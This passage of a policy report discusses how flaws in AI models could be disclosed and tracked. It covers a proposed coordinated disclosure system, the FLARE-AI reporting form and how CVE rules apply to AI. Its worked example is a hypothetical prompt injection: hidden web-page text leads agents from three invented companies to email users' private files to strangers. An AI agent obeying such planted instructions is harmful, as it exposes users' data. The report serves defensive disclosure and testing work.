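In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. Researchers would use a standard report, so that any developer could reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, including those unrelated to hacking, and would give researchers legal protection. A coordination centre would pass reports to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

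A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow published rules. Without one, researchers who send harmful requests to a commercial model risk losing access, as some academics already have. But a company can only waive its own claims, so its promise does not protect researchers from criminal prosecution. For example, if a test makes an image model produce sexual images of children, just keeping the evidence may be a crime.

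A follow-up project has built part of what the 2025 paper proposed. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. One OpenAI form had 7 fields and MITRE's had 53. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The team found little evidence that developers shared the reports they received with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw. Most systems collected only the model's name, or left further details to an open text box. Developers said they also needed the version, the user's location and how the user had reached the model, because a model may behave differently on a website, through an API or inside another company's product.

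FLARE-AI is a free, open-source form that replaces these separate reports with one. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and skips those that don't apply. It produces a report that software can read and, if the researcher agrees, sends it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. If a report involves child sexual abuse material, the form shows the researcher where to report it and does not accept a submission.

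The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and several of the intended recipients of reports have committed to connecting their systems to it. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. It also does only part of a coordination centre's job. By default it doesn't store reports, which protects them from theft but prevents it from tracking a case to the point where every developer has fixed the flaw. It also gives no legal protection to researchers who send reports through it.

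The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues weaknesses in models, and MITRE ATLAS describes the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. A maintainer could use the incident reports to decide which attacks matter most and ATLAS's categories to check for gaps in its test suite.

AI developers have also started to join CVE. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its policy covers technical security flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). The policy applies to flaws discovered outside the company's normal internal security work, so OpenAI's CVE records are a poor guide to how many flaws its own staff find.

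### One attack on three hosted models

Suppose a researcher finds a new way to hide instructions in a web page, so that an AI agent reading the page emails the user's private files to a stranger. The attack works on agents from three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, which run their models on their own servers. Alder is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and accepts the report. Birch is not a CNA. Cedar is a CNA but says the attack does not exploit a vulnerability.

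CVE's rules forbid Cedar from rejecting the report just because its product uses AI. The attack also breaks an obvious security policy, that strangers should not get a user's files. But under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability. Cedar could argue that its filter for hidden instructions was never meant to catch everything. The researcher could reply that the flaw is that the agent obeys instructions on a web page, whatever the filter does. The researcher has the better argument, and a CNA that still can't decide after a serious effort should assign an identifier.

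Cedar's position would be stronger if the attack were a jailbreak that got the model to write a scam letter. CVE covers harm to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a scam letter may not harm any of these in Cedar's system. CVE could therefore list many prompt injections but would probably exclude a large share of the jailbreaks in an attack suite.

The rules on who assigns the identifier work well for all three companies. Alder assigns its own, and a research CNA or the CNA of last resort can assign one for Birch. A research CNA should try to warn Birch first, but the CNA of last resort may skip this to save effort, so Birch could learn of the flaw from the public record. A Root can overrule Cedar within days if the attack is already public, but the researcher has to start a dispute if it is still secret. An attack suite could adopt the same arrangement, as long as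 the body with the final say didn't belong to the developers.

The attack gets three identifiers because each company can fix its model without the others and, as far as anyone outside knows, the models share no code. Separate identifiers help track repairs, since Alder may finish months before Birch. If all three agents had used the same faulty open-source browser tool, one identifier would have covered them all.

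The rule is harder to apply within one company. Suppose the researcher has 40 versions of the hidden text, and Alder's first fix blocks 25 of them. Because those 25 could evidently be fixed without the other 15, a strict reader might count at least two flaws, or even 40 if Alder could block each version separately. Another reader might count one weakness that Alder has only partly repaired. When a fix is incomplete, CVE lets a CNA use either a new identifier or the old one for what remains. The same attack on three companies could therefore produce anywhere from 3 to 120 identifiers, and a company with fewer CVE records may only have grouped more versions under each identifier.

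Readers also can't tell from three separate identifiers that the same attack worked on all three companies' models. CVE records should name a general type of weakness from a standard catalogue, but that type would include many other attacks. A suite maintainer should instead give the attack class one identifier and attach a separate result for each model. The maintainer would record 40 versions of an attack as 40 tests of one class, and nobody would have to decide how many flaws they represent.

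**Timing.** Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' AI services to report it to each company separately. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had the same policy, only the researcher might know that all three were vulnerable. Alder could fix its model in a week and publish a record that helped people attack the other two. CVE encourages CNAs to work together when their scopes overlap, but each company's scope here covers only its own product, and Birch isn't a CNA. One body needs to hold the full list of affected companies and set a common publication date. CERT/CC already does this for software, and a suite maintainer that had just tested all three models would also know whom to warn.

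**Affected versions.** A CVE record for ordinary software can include the steps users should take. NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser before version 1.2025.288.15 and directs users to upgrade to that version. Users of a hosted service have no update to install. A record for ChatGPT, copied in CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List*, gives the affected version as a date, "through 2025-03-30".

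CVE accepts dates and has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so Alder could publish a valid record. But readers could learn little from the date about which systems were vulnerable. On the same day, Alder might serve two snapshots of its model and use one filter for consumers and another for business customers. A different company might also sell an agent that runs Alder's model with its own standing instructions. The record would need to name the snapshot, the filter and the product, but outsiders often can't see the filter's version or tell when a company changes it.

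**Proof of a fix.** CVE asks CNAs to list fixed versions where they can, but it does not make them prove that a fix works. Outsiders can read the changed code in open-source software, but they can only test a hosted model by attacking it again. Suppose the attack worked on Alder's agent 30% of the time, and after the fix Alder tries it 50 times without success. Those 50 failures can't rule out a success rate of almost 6%, which would be enough for a criminal who can put the hidden text on thousands of pages. They also don't show whether a reworded attack would work. A maintainer should replace the word "fixed" with the success rate before and after, the number of attempts, and the result of a fresh effort to rewrite the attack. It should also check that the agent still handles ordinary web pages, since an agent that refused to read any page would pass the attack tests.

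### A list of flaws and a suite that can be run

A CVE record has to describe a flaw and link to at least one public source, but it doesn't have to include a working attack. This is sensible for a list anyone can read, but it means nobody can tell from the record alone whether Alder's agent still leaks files. To find out, a tester needs the hidden text, a simulated inbox, a harness to run the agent and a grader to check what it sent.

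Listing a flaw does not get it fixed either. Anthropic (2026) said that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Some projects may have fixed flaws without Anthropic hearing about it. The share could also be quite different for flaws in AI models, since these were flaws that models found in ordinary software. But a maintainer with a runnable test for each flaw could check whether it had been fixed instead of waiting to be told.

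Runnable tests cost much more to maintain than CVE records, because an attack result may be out of date after the next model update, while a CVE record about a 2025 browser will still be accurate in 2030. If a suite had 500 attacks and its maintainer ran each one 300 times on ten models, every full update would take 1.5 million runs, in addition to the work of writing new attacks and checking graders. A year without funding would also do more harm to an attack suite, whose scores would be for models that companies no longer sell, than to CVE, which would have a gap in its list.

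CVE also excludes some of what a suite most needs to cover. A CNA can't assign an identifier to a flaw it expects to stay secret, which rules out held-out tests. It also shouldn't assign one for a product that was never publicly available, which rules out models tested before release. The maintainer would therefore need private identifiers. When an attack became public and met CVE's rules, the maintainer could add the CVE identifier to its entry. An approved tester who read the public record could then ask to run the matching test.
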